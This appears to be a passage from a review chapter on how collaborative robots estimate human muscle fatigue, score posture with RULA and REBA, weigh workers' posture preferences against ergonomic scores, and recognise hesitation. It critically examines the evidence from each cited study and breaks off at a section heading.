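Pushing a robot takes effort, and the same push is harder when the arm is tired. The learning rules in earlier sections don't account for this, because they give effort a fixed penalty. Someone whose shoulder aches may let the robot hold a cup too high because correcting it hurts, and the robot may take the lack of correction as approval. A robot that could tell how tired people are could allow for this and take over some of the work.

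Effort is how hard the muscles are working now, while fatigue is the strength they have lost through use. The most direct way to measure fatigue is to have the person push as hard as they can every few minutes and see how far the force has dropped, but this interrupts the work and adds to the fatigue. Robots therefore estimate fatigue from signals they can record while the person works.

### From muscle to number

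In electromyography (EMG), the voltage from an active muscle swings rapidly above and below zero. Software filters out noise, flips the negative swings to positive and smooths the result into an amplitude. The amplitude means little by itself, because it depends on the person's skin, fat and muscle and on where the electrodes sit. Before work starts, the person therefore tenses each muscle as hard as they can, and the software divides every later reading by the reading from that maximal contraction:

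A = EMG amplitude ÷ amplitude at maximal contraction

If the maximum is 0.8 millivolts and the muscle gives 0.24 millivolts during sawing, its activity A is 0.3, or 30% of maximum.

During a steady hold, the signal's amplitude, A, gradually rises as the muscle tires, even though the load stays the same. The median frequency, which has half the signal's power below it and half above, falls, partly because electrical impulses travel more slowly along tired fibres. If half the power lies below 80 hertz at the start and below 64 hertz two minutes later, the median frequency has fallen by 20%. Rising amplitude together with falling median frequency is the classic sign of fatigue.

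This sign is fairly dependable when a person holds still. At work, other things affect both measures.

| | Amplitude | Median frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Sweat | Usually weakens the signal, so effort looks lower | Can shift as the contact between skin and electrode changes |
| Electrode shift | Comes from different fibres, so the old maximum no longer applies | Can rise or fall without any fatigue |
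| Changing posture | Changes for the same force, because the muscle slides under the electrode and changes length | Varies with muscle length and force, which can hide or imitate fatigue |

In *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2017) first tried median frequency on people sawing wood with a robot. The results were unpredictable and inconsistent, probably because muscle activity rises and falls so quickly during sawing. The researchers also found it hard to choose how long a stretch of signal to analyse.

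Another option is to train a classifier on recorded signals. *Fatigue detection for human aware adaptation in human-robot collaboration* (Kumar, Jujjavarapu and colleagues, 2021) uses a low-cost muscle sensor to classify people as fatigued or not fatigued. A robot that has to decide when to step in and how much to help would need more than two categories.

### Adding up effort over time

Peternel and colleagues decided to keep a running total of effort instead. Their formula comes from electronics, where a capacitor charges quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Each muscle has a fatigue index V between 0 and 1, which changes at a rate of

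(1 − V) × A ÷ C when A is at least 0.1, and

−V × R ÷ C when A is below 0.1.

C is the muscle's capacity, which is larger for muscles that take longer to tire. R is the recovery rate, which the researchers set to a conservative 0.5.

Suppose C is 60 seconds and someone works steadily with A at 0.3. After t seconds, V is 1 − e^(−0.3t/60).

| Time | What the person is doing | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starts work | 0 |
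| 71 seconds | Still working | 0.30 |
| 200 seconds | Stops to rest | 0.63 |
| 320 seconds | Has rested for two minutes | 0.23 |

Two minutes of rest bring V down to 37% of its value at the start of the break.

To find C, the researchers had each person hold a muscle at 20% and at 50% of maximum until it became too uncomfortable to go on. They assumed that V had reached 0.993 at that point, calculated C for each hold and averaged the results. The resulting scale is misleading because a fatigue index of 30% doesn't mean that someone is 30% of the way to their limit. With C at 60 seconds, the person in the example could keep up 30% activity for about 16 and a half minutes, but V reaches 0.3 after 71 seconds, only 7% of that time.

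The calibration also depends on people contracting the muscle as hard as they can. Peternel and colleagues recommend repeating the maximal contraction each time someone reattaches the electrodes, but they think C can carry over from one session to the next. If C stays at 60 seconds and the person reaches only 70% of their true maximum in the repeated contraction, activity that should count as 0.21 counts as 0.3, so V reaches 0.3 after 71 seconds instead of 102.

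The cut-off at 0.1 is crude too. The formula treats a muscle at 9% of maximum as recovering as fast as one at complete rest, while a muscle at 10% keeps tiring until V approaches 1. More fundamentally, the formula doesn't measure whether the muscle has become weaker. Someone who spends the morning lifting crates and puts the electrodes on after lunch starts with V at zero.

### Letting the robot take over

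Four men tested the system by sawing wood with a KUKA robot arm holding the other end of the saw. Electrodes recorded activity in the front and back of the shoulder muscle. When a man pulled the saw, the robot made its virtual spring as soft as 75 newtons per metre. When he relaxed, the robot stiffened the spring to as much as 1,500 newtons per metre and pulled the saw back. It learned the path and rhythm of the strokes as they sawed.

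Once V reached 0.3 for either part of the muscle, the robot began to drive the saw, and the man only had to steady his end. In a second task, each man held a polishing machine with the robot. The robot learned how hard he pressed. At the same threshold, it took over the pressing while he continued to choose where to polish.

| Average muscle activity | Before the robot took over | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
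| Sawing | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Polishing | 17.2% | 4.6% |

The robot clearly relieved the men of most of the work. But muscle activity would also have fallen if the robot had taken over after a fixed number of strokes, and the study had no such comparison. V also fell after the takeover, but the formula guarantees this whenever activity drops below 10%. The researchers did not measure whether the men's shoulders had weakened by the time the robot took over or regained strength afterwards.

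Taking over can have drawbacks. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a polishing experiment in which a high level of assistance helped people recover but made them less aware of what was happening around them. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants felt safer when they had full control of the robot than when it tracked their intentions and adapted to them, though they also reported more physical fatigue. One participant explained that with full control, the robot "wasn't moving on its own".

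In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues place the sawing system among methods for work that people and robots cannot divide into separate tasks. When the work can be divided, the robot may take over whole tasks, often based on posture scores. They also mention a later sawing study on how people adapt when a robot abruptly switches between leading and following, and warn that such methods are often tailored to one task.

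A robot can also respond to fatigue by making the task easier. In *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators*, Thacham-Poyil, Steuber and Amirabdollahian (2020) tested this in arm training with 30 healthy people and found that it made sessions last longer. Longer sessions are a sensible goal for training, but a factory worker might not see them as a benefit.

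Fatigue also affects what the robot learns. The sawing robot copied its strokes from someone who was getting tired, and Peternel and colleagues point out that people's technique can get worse as they tire. They suggest that a robot with a higher takeover threshold should stop learning before the person's fatigue reaches that threshold, or give more weight to movements the person made while fresh. A robot that learns from physical corrections could do the same.

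### Estimating load without electrodes

Electrodes cost money, can be uncomfortable and reach only muscles near the skin. *Anticipatory Robot Assistance for the Prevention of Human Static Joint Overloading* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the extra torque a load puts on each of a person's joints, using the person's centre of pressure and a model of their body. The centre of pressure is the point under the feet where the ground's upward push is centred.

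A force plate is a platform that measures how hard and where a person's feet press. Suppose a 70-kilogram person stands on one and holds a 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of them without otherwise moving. The plate's reading rises to 80 kilograms, and the centre of pressure shifts forward by (10 × 40) ÷ 80 = 5 centimetres. From these two changes, the robot can calculate that the person is holding 10 kilograms 40 centimetres out, which adds about 39 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder. People also lean and bend as they work, so the body model has to predict where the centre of pressure would be without the box in each posture.

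*An Online Multi-Index Approach to Human Ergonomics Assessment in the Workplace* (Lorenzini, Kim and Ajoudani, 2021) tested this estimate on 12 people, who wore motion-tracking suits and lifted boxes of 2.5, 5 and 10 kilograms. Heavier boxes increased both the estimated overload and the activity in most of the muscles recorded. At the front of the shoulder, muscle activity was 51% higher with the 5-kilogram box than with the 2.5-kilogram box, and 113% higher with the 10-kilogram box.

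The method did badly when the same people drilled into wooden panels. It counts only vertical loads, and the panel partly supported the drill, so the estimated overload stayed low however hard they pushed forward. A second measure, based on a force sensor in the drill's handle, picked up the pushing. Participants also had to move only forwards, backwards, up and down, because the body model didn't cover twisting or reaching sideways.

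A load that is harmless for a moment can tire someone who holds it long enough. In an earlier study, *A New Overloading Fatigue Model for Ergonomic Risk Assessment*, Lorenzini, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore added up joint overload over time. They used the same kind of charging curve as in the sawing study, with joint torque in place of muscle activity, and treated any load below a third of the joint's maximum as rest. For comparison, they recorded EMG while ten people held 1.5 kilograms with one arm raised in front of them, and used the signal's mean frequency, which falls with fatigue much as the median does.

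| Length of hold | Fall in frequency, front of shoulder | Rise in estimated shoulder fatigue | Fall in frequency, biceps | Rise in estimated elbow fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 7% | 65% | 0% | 32% |
| 60 seconds | 16% | 87% | 4% | 46% |
| 90 seconds | 25% | 94% | 8% | 57% |

The researchers conclude that the two trends are comparable. Both increased with the length of the hold, but this is weak evidence of agreement because anything that accumulates over time would do the same. After 30 seconds, the model estimated elbow fatigue at 32%, while the frequency of the biceps signal hadn't fallen at all.

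They then tried the model with a robot that held a car bumper while one woman painted it. When estimated fatigue in her shoulder passed a threshold, the robot lowered the bumper so that she could drop her arm. Later, after she had been bending to reach the bottom edge, estimated fatigue in her hip passed the threshold and the robot raised the bumper. If the tool's weight is known in advance, as it was here, this method needs only motion tracking and no force plate.

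The force between the person and the robot can also substitute for electrodes. Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *A Selective Muscle Fatigue Management Approach to Ergonomic Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, measured this force at the robot's hand and tracked the person's arm with cameras. A detailed simulation of the arm can calculate how hard each muscle must pull to produce a given force in a given posture, but it is too slow to run during work. The researchers therefore ran it in advance for many postures and forces, and trained a faster model to reproduce its results. They then used the estimated muscle forces in place of A in the fatigue formula from the sawing study.

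Because this method estimates each muscle's fatigue separately, a robot can rest some muscles while others work. In one experiment, six men drilled into an object that the robot held. When the fatigue index for any working muscle reached 0.7, the robot turned the object so that the man pushed in a different direction, using the opposing muscles. The model can also help plan where someone should work. For a person polishing with an upward force of 40 newtons, it predicted that the best position would allow 28.6 seconds of work before a muscle reached its limit. With a downward force, where gravity helps, it predicted 907 seconds.

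Many combinations of muscle forces can produce the same push, and the simulation uses the one with the least overall activation. It misses co-contraction, in which people tense opposing muscles at the same time to keep a joint steady. Someone who grips a drill nervously may tire quickly even though the force on the workpiece is small. EMG can detect this effort if the electrodes are on the right muscles. A force sensor on the robot also records nothing when the person works away from it.

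Heart rate rises with physical work, and a chest strap or wristband can measure it. But it responds to the whole body's effort, so it can't show that one shoulder is close to its limit. It also rises with heat and anxiety. Lagomarsino and colleagues discuss using electrocardiograms to assess arousal and stress, and Fant-Male and Pieters describe systems that estimate mental workload from variation in the time between heartbeats. If a worker's heart speeds up as the robot approaches with a heavy part, the robot can't determine from heart rate alone whether the part or the robot is the cause.

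### Unable or unwilling?

Suppose a person and a robot are lifting a panel together and the person's side starts to sink. The robot should lift harder if the person is too tired to hold the panel up, but follow them down if they want it lower. The movement and the force on the panel could be identical in both cases.

Muscle activity can help the robot tell why the panel is sinking. A person whose muscles are working hard is probably struggling to hold it up, while one whose muscles are barely active may be lowering it on purpose. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, built this reasoning into a rehabilitation device worn on the arm. An assist-as-needed device is meant to give only the help the wearer needs, so that patients keep using their own muscles.

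The device estimates the path the wearer intends and their capability, which is the torque they can produce at the elbow. Capability is roughly the torque they are producing divided by their muscle activity. If 30% activity produces 12 newton-metres, the estimate is 40 newton-metres. If the same activity later produces only 9, the estimate drops to 30.

An attribution gate, α, decides which estimate should change. Persistent pushing against the device's path counts as evidence of a different intention. A mismatch between muscle activity and torque counts as evidence of changed capability. The gate moves towards

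α = (intention evidence + ½ baseline) ÷ (intention evidence + capability evidence + baseline),

where the baseline is a small constant that keeps weak evidence from pushing α to an extreme. With 0.3 for intention, 0.1 for capability and a baseline of 0.1, α is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7, so the device mostly changes the path. If the two pieces of evidence swap values, α is 0.3 and it mostly changes its estimate of capability.

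The gate responded in the right direction when nine healthy young people reached for targets at three heights, with or without weights on their wrists. The device was not told which target they were aiming for. Without weights, α averaged 0.49 for the middle target, 0.57 for the low one and 0.62 for the high one. Adding weight lowered it to about 0.4 for the middle target.

Li and colleagues also report an average tracking error of 0.017 radians with the gate, 0.041 without it and 0.127 for a simpler controller that kept to a fixed path. But they measured error against the path the controller was following at the time, so a controller that moves its path towards the person's arm will score well whether or not it has correctly inferred why the arm moved. The difference between the versions with and without the gate was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

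In a second experiment, the same people moved a cup before and after a tiring bout of weight-lifting.

| Measure | Change after weight-lifting | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated capability | Fell by 8–11 newton-metres, from about 46 | No (p = 0.331) |
| Assistance from the device | Rose by 0.25–0.30 newton-metres | No (p = 0.488) |
| Median EMG frequency | Fell from 51.7 to 49.4 hertz | No |
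| Tracking error | Rose by 0.007–0.025 radians | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The averages moved in the expected directions, but only the rise in tracking error was significant, and that alone doesn't show that the device recognised fatigue. The extra assistance was about enough to hold 100 grams at the end of a forearm. Li and colleagues emphasise that capability and assistance each changed in the same direction for every participant. The p-values make this doubtful, because the test the researchers describe could not have given a p-value above about 0.35 if assistance had risen in all nine people.

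Li and colleagues acknowledge that the device's estimate of a person's "capability" can reflect an unmodelled load as well as fatigue. For example, if someone has a weight strapped to their wrist, the device lowers its estimate even though their arm is no weaker, because its model doesn't include the weight. This may not matter for a device that only has to decide how much to help, but it would matter to a worker whose employer read the same number as a measure of their strength.

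The study also did not test unwillingness. Everyone was trying to reach the target they had been shown, so the device only had to recognise a change of aim. Someone who is holding back would show low muscle activity and low torque, but someone with central fatigue, in which the nervous system drives the muscles less strongly, can show the same. Comparing activity with torque would not distinguish the two.

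### Do the estimates match how tired people feel?

Peternel and colleagues suggest that a factory could use their index, V, to take a worker off the production line at a certain level of fatigue. This raises legal questions about such data. It also depends on V reflecting the worker's condition, which researchers could check by asking workers whether they feel tired when V is high.

There is little evidence on whether these fatigue estimates match how tired people feel. The sawing study did not compare its fatigue index, V, with people's own ratings of tiredness, and Lorenzini and colleagues left questionnaires for future work in their 2019 study. Both fatigue models partly reflect how people feel, because the researchers set the models' parameters from how long each person could hold a position. But this links the index to a person's experience only at the end of a steady hold. It doesn't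 show whether the two match during varied work or at the low index values at which the sawing robot took over.

The two models give different fatigue values when a person reaches their limit. In the sawing study, the value, V, is 0.993. Lorenzini and colleagues instead assume that fatigue at the limit equals the load as a share of the joint's maximum, so someone holding a load at 40% of maximum would reach their limit at 0.4. For that person, a reading of 0.4 would mean exhaustion in Lorenzini and colleagues' model but an early stage of fatigue in the sawing study's model.

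Zhao, Charoonsrisawad and Ichiyama (2025), in *A non-invasive, quantitative method for detection of muscle fatigue*, did collect ratings alongside EMG. Healthy volunteers curled and held a four-kilogram dumbbell in four sets, with breaks that shrank from 90 to 30 seconds, and rated their exertion on the Borg scale, a standard numerical measure. Their ratings rose significantly from the first set to the last. This confirms that people notice fatigue building up in such a task, but the study did not involve a robot or test either of the robots' models.

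Until researchers make that comparison, a robot that relies on such an index may take over from someone who feels fine, or leave someone struggling because the index is low. A button or a spoken request would let the person correct the robot in either case.

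## How does a robot judge posture, and what if the worker prefers another?

An awkward posture can injure someone over months or years even if they never get very tired on any one day. Kee (2022), in *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review*, describes awkward and static postures as a strong risk factor for musculoskeletal disorders, which include injuries to muscles, tendons and joints. These disorders made up about 67% of occupational injuries and illnesses in Korea in 2019.

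A robot that holds a workpiece can lower it, turn it or bring it closer so the person doesn't have to stretch. To do this, it needs a score for how bad a posture is, and researchers often take that score from checklists designed for human observers.

### Scoring a reach by hand

McAtamney and Corlett (1993), in *RULA*, introduced Rapid Upper Limb Assessment for investigating workplaces where people report upper limb disorders. An observer watches someone work, without special equipment, and picks a few postures to score. According to *Musculoskeletal Risks*, these are the postures that the worker repeats most, holds for more than 10–15% of the task, or is most likely to be harmed by. In 2000, Hignett and McAtamney introduced Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA), which suits the varied postures of health care and other service work. REBA also scores how easy the load is to grip and whether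 the posture changes suddenly. RULA scores run from 1 to 7 and REBA scores from 1 to 15, and higher scores mean more risk.

Suppose a robot holds out a tray and a person leans forward to take a small part from it six times a minute. The Ergonomics Center's *Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA)* (2020), a scoring sheet from North Carolina State University, gives these points:

| Body part | Posture | Points |
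|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | Raised 60° forward | 3 |
| Forearm | Elbow bent only 30° | 2 |
| Wrist | Bent 10° | 2 |
| Wrist twist | Near the middle of its range | 1 |
| Neck | Bent 15° forward | 2 |
| Trunk | Bent 25° forward | 3 |
| Legs | Supported and balanced | 1 |

The observer then looks up combined scores in the center's *RULA Quick Reference Tables* (2020). The arm and wrist points give a combined score of 4, as do the neck, trunk and leg points. Repeating the movement more than four times a minute adds 1 to each score, while a part lighter than two kilograms adds nothing. In the last table, two scores of 5 give a grand score of 6. A grand score of 1 or 2 is acceptable unless the person holds or repeats the posture for long, 5 or 6 means changes are needed soon, and 7 means they are needed immediately.

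A robot can fill in the same checklist many times a second if it knows the person's joint angles. Motion capture can measure these angles, and *Ergonomically Intelligent Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a way to estimate them from the robot's own trajectory while the person works with it. A computer also applies the rules more consistently than people do. In one study that Kee reviews, 50 new raters agreed with one another only 58% of the time using RULA and 50% using REBA.

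The choice of checklist matters too. In 30 of the 36 studies that applied both, RULA rated the postures as riskier than REBA did.

### Why a planner needs a slope

Small changes to the reach have uneven effects on its score.

| Change to the original reach | Grand score |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Trunk bent 21° instead of 25° | 6 |
| Trunk bent 19° | 4 |
| Trunk upright | 4 |
| Upper arm raised 46° instead of 60° | 6 |
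| Upper arm raised 44° | 5 |

Straightening the trunk from 21° to 19° lowers the score by two points, but straightening it the rest of the way doesn't lower the score further. A two-degree tracking error could therefore have the same effect on the score as a real change in posture.

Many motion planners improve a posture by following a gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each joint moved slightly. On a flat step the gradient is zero, so it gives the planner no direction to follow. At the edge of a step the gradient is undefined. A planner can instead try thousands of postures and compare their scores, but this is slow.

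In *DULA and DEBA*, Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2022) trained two neural networks, DULA to approximate the RULA checklist and DEBA to approximate REBA. The networks' scores vary smoothly, so they can fall between whole numbers, such as 4.6, and a computer can calculate how they change with each joint. To train the networks, the researchers wrote a script that fills in the checklists, checked it with several ergonomists and used it to score six million postures for each network. Low scores are rare among random postures, so they generated extra postures close to a neutral stance.

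When the researchers rounded the outputs, DULA matched RULA for 99.73% of the test postures and DEBA matched REBA for 99.16%. These figures measure how closely the networks reproduce the checklists, including whatever the checklists get wrong about injury.

Yazdani and colleagues then searched for better postures in four simulated tasks. Each round of the search took about 0.19 seconds using DULA's gradients and about 162 seconds using RULA with 10,000 trial postures. The RULA search found the target postures with the lowest scores, but the two methods gave similar results once a simulated person had moved towards the targets. DULA therefore made the search fast enough to use during work, but it didn't find better postures. The simulated person took longer to finish the tasks when following the advice, and the researchers had not yet tested the advice on real people.

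### Moving the work to move the worker

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, get a smooth slope more simply. They choose a best posture and measure how far the person is from it. In their ergonomic field, every combination of joint angles has a value:

value = √(sum of (joint weight × angle from best posture)²)

The arm model has three shoulder angles, each with a weight of 1, and one elbow angle with a weight of 2. Suppose one shoulder angle is 60° from the best posture and the elbow is 30° from it. Doubling the elbow's difference gives a value of √(60² + 60²), or about 85. Moving the elbow one degree closer lowers the value by about 1.4, compared with about 0.7 for the shoulder. The robot combines this slope with the direction of the goal to work out a path for the person's hand, then gently guides the hand along it.

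Many arm postures can put the hand in the same place, which is a problem for planning only where the hand should go. Planning with joint angles avoids this problem. In a simulation with a two-joint arm, the new planner solved all 100 random cases, while one that used hand positions solved 62.

The researchers also tested the field with a two-armed robot that held a workpiece while a person drilled into it. Three people did nine trials each. Compared with a planner that took the direct route, the field lowered their average ergonomic scores by 7.3%, 10.3% and 3.1%. When two people carried large objects with the robot, the reductions ranged from 0.7% to 5.6% per arm. Activity also fell in most of the monitored muscles, which is better evidence because a planner designed to reduce ergonomic cost should lower an ergonomic score. In the drilling task, both planners used the same start and end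 points, so the comparison mainly covers how people got into position, which may matter less than how they stood while drilling.

A month earlier, the same laboratory had published a method for improving the posture itself. In *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a person and a two-armed robot carry an object together. The robot looks for joint angles that minimise

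a × (posture score)² + b × (shortfall in strength)² + c × (change from the person's own posture)².

The first term is a posture score, which comes from a modified version of REBA and counts only the worse arm. The second term favours postures in which the arms can push well against the load. The third discourages large changes to the posture the person chose. The robot then moves the object so that the person's arms follow it into the new posture while their hands stay where they gripped it.

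Converting a stepped score into a smooth one by hand is error-prone. The paper's replacement for REBA's shoulder score rises smoothly to 1.125 at 45° and then jumps to 2, so the score the planner uses still has a step there.

Three people took part in 30 trials, carrying boxes and tables of 3 to 4.5 kilograms. Each person first gripped the object the way they preferred. After the robot adjusted their posture, average activity across eight arm and shoulder muscles fell by 17%, 37% and 39% for the three people. These reductions are large, but the study did not test what happened when the robot moved people to some other posture.

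The averages also hide muscles that worked harder. In one of the second person's trials, average activity fell by 36%, but activity in one muscle of the left arm rose by half. Someone with an old injury in that arm might have chosen the first grip to protect that muscle.

### Giving the robot the worst tasks

Some tasks are awkward however the robot holds the work, and it may be better for the robot to take them over. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe several ways to choose these tasks. One system gives a task to the robot when the REBA score would exceed a safe threshold, and reorders the rest so that strenuous tasks don't follow one another. Another estimates wear by combining RULA scores with the time spent in each posture. When wear passes a limit, the robot gets the demanding tasks until the person has recovered. Including time matters because RULA alone gives the same score to a static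 posture held for two minutes and one held for an hour.

Load can also be uneven within one body. A system in Lagomarsino and colleagues' review keeps a separate fatigue value for each of six joints and prefers to give the person tasks that load the fresher ones. With two joints, the comparison might look like this:

| | Shoulder | Elbow | Overlap with existing fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fatigue | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
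| Load from overhead screws | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32 |
| Load from bench assembly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.16 |

The person would get the bench assembly and the robot the overhead screws, although the two tasks involve the same total load.

The same calculation can include a worker's preferences. In another system, a worker can say "I have a headache", which a posture score could not detect, and a language model raises the penalty for giving them any task that would make it worse. But a robot that keeps taking tasks away can leave the worker bored or inattentive, and Lagomarsino and colleagues warn against giving it too much authority.

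### When the worker wants to stand differently

RULA's angle bands are the same for everyone. Kee notes that neither checklist accounts for individual factors, and both also leave out recovery time, vibration and psychosocial conditions. A worker may lean forward to see the tip of a drill, keep an elbow straight because bending it hurts, or reach further than necessary to save a step, but the checklist scores only the posture and not the reason for it.

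One response is to let the worker's preferences set the robot's behaviour. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives*, Cella, Ristic and colleagues (2026) had a robot hold a curved piece of about one square metre while a person spray-painted it with food colouring. A camera followed the painter's hand, and when the hand turned, the robot turned the piece further, so the painter didn't have to reach around it. After each run, the painter said whether it was better than, as good as or worse than their favourite so far. An algorithm used these answers to choose new settings for the robot's speed, its responsiveness and how much it amplified the hand's rotation.

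Fifteen students took part. The sideways spread of their hand positions was 29% to 73% smaller than when they painted a piece that stayed still. The vertical spread fell by 31% on average but rose for two people, by about 25% and 13%, though those two now kept their hands below shoulder height. The students' preferred durations ranged from about 14 to 50 seconds, so one speed would not have suited everyone. People of similar height tended to choose similar settings for the robot's rotation, which suggests that body size partly explains their preferences.

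In this task, the settings people preferred mostly improved their posture compared with painting a motionless piece. The study didn't compare those settings with ones chosen to minimise strain, so it doesn't show which are better for the body. The robot did most of the extra moving, so the painters rarely had to choose between comfort and speed.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* gives a clearer example of such a choice, although it compares ways of controlling a robot and not postures. The averages for its ten participants put numbers on the trade-off between feeling safe and getting tired that the previous section described:

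| | Full human control | Robot tracks intentions and corrects its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 64 seconds | 167 seconds |
| Average force the person applied | 9.4 newtons | 1.0 newton |
| Energy the person spent | 31.8 joules | 8.9 joules |
| Felt safe (1–5) | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Felt physically tired (1–5) | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Satisfied (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The safety result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers report a significant advantage for full control only over a version of the robot that did not correct its mistakes, which scored 3.4. The difference in satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Still, people did not clearly prefer the mode in which they felt safest and finished soonest. A robot would get a different answer depending on whether it asked them which mode felt safe or which one satisfied them, so the preference it records depends partly on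 the question.

### Does a lower score mean fewer injuries?

How strongly a robot should push its advice depends on whether following it prevents injuries. *Ergonomically Intelligent Physical Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that its optimisation lowers the risk of injury, but its evidence is a lower DULA score in a demonstration task.

Kee's review of 81 studies found ten that tested whether checklist scores are associated with musculoskeletal disorders. Nine of them relied on symptom questionnaires. People already in pain may move differently, so a link between posture and pain doesn't show which came first.

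The tenth study, by Kee, used cases that doctors had diagnosed among workers in car manufacturing and construction. Both checklists were significantly associated with these disorders. Kee measured how well they separated cases from non-cases with percentage concordance, which is the share of all possible pairs of one case and one non-case in which the model gives the case the higher risk. It was 44.8% for RULA's action levels (the four bands of urgency) and 22.1% for REBA's. The levels often failed to tell the two groups apart. A scale with only a few levels produces many ties, and ties don't count as successes, so these figures don't mean that the checklists did worse than a coin toss.

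Even a strong association would not show that lowering someone's score protects them. Testing this would require following workers for months or years, some with posture-adjusting robots and some without. The experiments with the ergonomic field, two-handed carrying and painting measured muscle activity or hand movement during short tasks, and none tracked later injuries.

### A default the worker can refuse

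There is still a good case for optimising health by default. A fast but awkward posture saves time now, while the injury may come years later, so people can easily give the injury too little weight. They may also not have chosen their posture carefully. Li and colleagues point out that people tend to adapt to wherever an object is, and in their carrying study, people's preferred grips took more muscle activity on average than the postures the robot moved them to. A worker's posture may also reflect pressure to meet a quota rather than a personal preference.

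The worker knows things the robot can't measure, such as whether they have a bad elbow or can see the drill tip. They also notice at once if the new posture hurts, whereas nobody has shown that a lower risk score will spare them an injury. So on present evidence, a robot should offer the lower-risk posture first and let the worker refuse it. Yazdani and colleagues' system does this by suggesting a posture and letting the person accept as much or as little of the correction as they like.

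A compromise between the two postures may be worse than either. If a planner gives equal weight to a lean of 0° and the worker's preferred 40°, it will choose 20°, which may still strain the back without letting the worker see the hole.

The worker also needs to be able to refuse a posture physically. Li and colleagues' robot follows its ergonomic path using impedance control, so if the worker pushes the workpiece off that path, it will return, as the coffee cup did. A robot could instead learn from the push as a physical correction, with posture risk as one of its features. But if it has no feature for how well the worker can see the drill, it will infer that the worker cares less about posture and may offer worse postures in every later task.

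A limit could prevent that. Yazdani and colleagues distinguish between minimising risk throughout a task and avoiding only high-risk postures. With the second approach, the robot could let the worker choose any posture that scores 4 or less on RULA and step in only above that. In the reaching example, the worker could lean 19° without interference. However, the limit would still be subject to RULA's abrupt thresholds. Someone whose only painless posture scores 5 would also need a way to override it, preferably without having to disclose an old injury to people who can read the robot's records.

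## Does hesitation show doubt, disapproval or something else?

A worker who dislikes what a robot is doing may stop their hand halfway to a part, without pushing the robot or saying anything. Hesitation is a pause, slowing or reversal in a movement that a person has begun or was expected to begin. When two people reach for the same object, one often stops short and draws back, and the other can take this as a sign to go ahead.

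### What a hesitation looks like

In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) recorded people's arm motions as they reached with and without hesitating, and replayed the motions on a six-jointed robot arm. They then showed recordings of the people and the robot to 86 survey respondents, who scored whether they saw a hesitation. The respondents could recognise hesitations even in the robot arm, which has no face or voice.

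*What should a robot do?* (Moon, 2012) turned the recordings into the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile, a template for how the hand's acceleration changes over time. In an ordinary reach, the hand speeds up towards the object and then brakes. If someone breaks off the reach and withdraws, the backward acceleration that brakes the hand has to continue after it stops, to start it moving back. A robot that follows the template avoids a collision just as well as one that stops abruptly, and its motion also looks like a person giving way.

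People recognised these hesitations both as onlookers and while sharing a task with the robot. But the hesitations didn't significantly change how well the team performed or what people thought of the robot, compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial arms. *Negotiating with robots* (Moon, 2017) tested a later design in which the robot reacted to the person's movements in real time, so that the two could settle by gesture who would go first. With this design, the pair resolved conflicts faster and did the task significantly better. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) also report positive results for this kind of negotiation, compared with a robot that simply stops.

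Recognising a hesitation is easier than explaining it. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, showed 55 people animations of a robot arm approaching an object in four styles. The hesitant arm paused five times and backed away slowly three times. Of the viewers, 34 called it hesitant and 14 called it fearful, and the most common word in their own descriptions was "confused". Longer pauses made the hesitant arm look more hesitant and the fearful arm look more fearful. The arm that 47 people called confident also paused once, for 1.67 seconds, as long as each of the hesitant arm's pauses.

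The viewers had an easier task than a robot in a workshop would. They saw all four styles side by side, and their options included the four intended answers, so they could match some styles by elimination.

### From hesitant robots to hesitant people

Most of this research is about making a robot's hesitation clear to people, and much less is about detecting hesitation in people. Findings from the first kind of study don't automatically apply to the second, because viewers may agree that a motion looks hesitant even if most people who are unsure never move that way.

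For *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) asked 14 dancers to reach for a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, and collected 84 recordings of arm movements. They leave recognition to future work, but others could use the published recordings to build a detector. Because the dancers performed hesitancy on request, the detector would learn what hesitation looks like when someone wants it to be seen, whereas a worker who is unsure which screw to use has no reason to show it.

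Some detectors look for confusion, a state related to hesitation. In *Uh, This One?*, Stiber, Bohus and Andrist define confusion as the moments when someone doing a physical task is stuck and needs help. Simple models based on behaviour such as gaze, head position and hand movements detected these moments about as well as deep networks trained on full video, even in tasks that were not in the training data. *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior* (2025) predicts from people's reactions to a robot's failure whether the robot's explanation will confuse them. Weill-Tessier and Gellersen (2018) proposed a way to assess computer users' hesitation from their gaze and touch.

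### Measuring still hands

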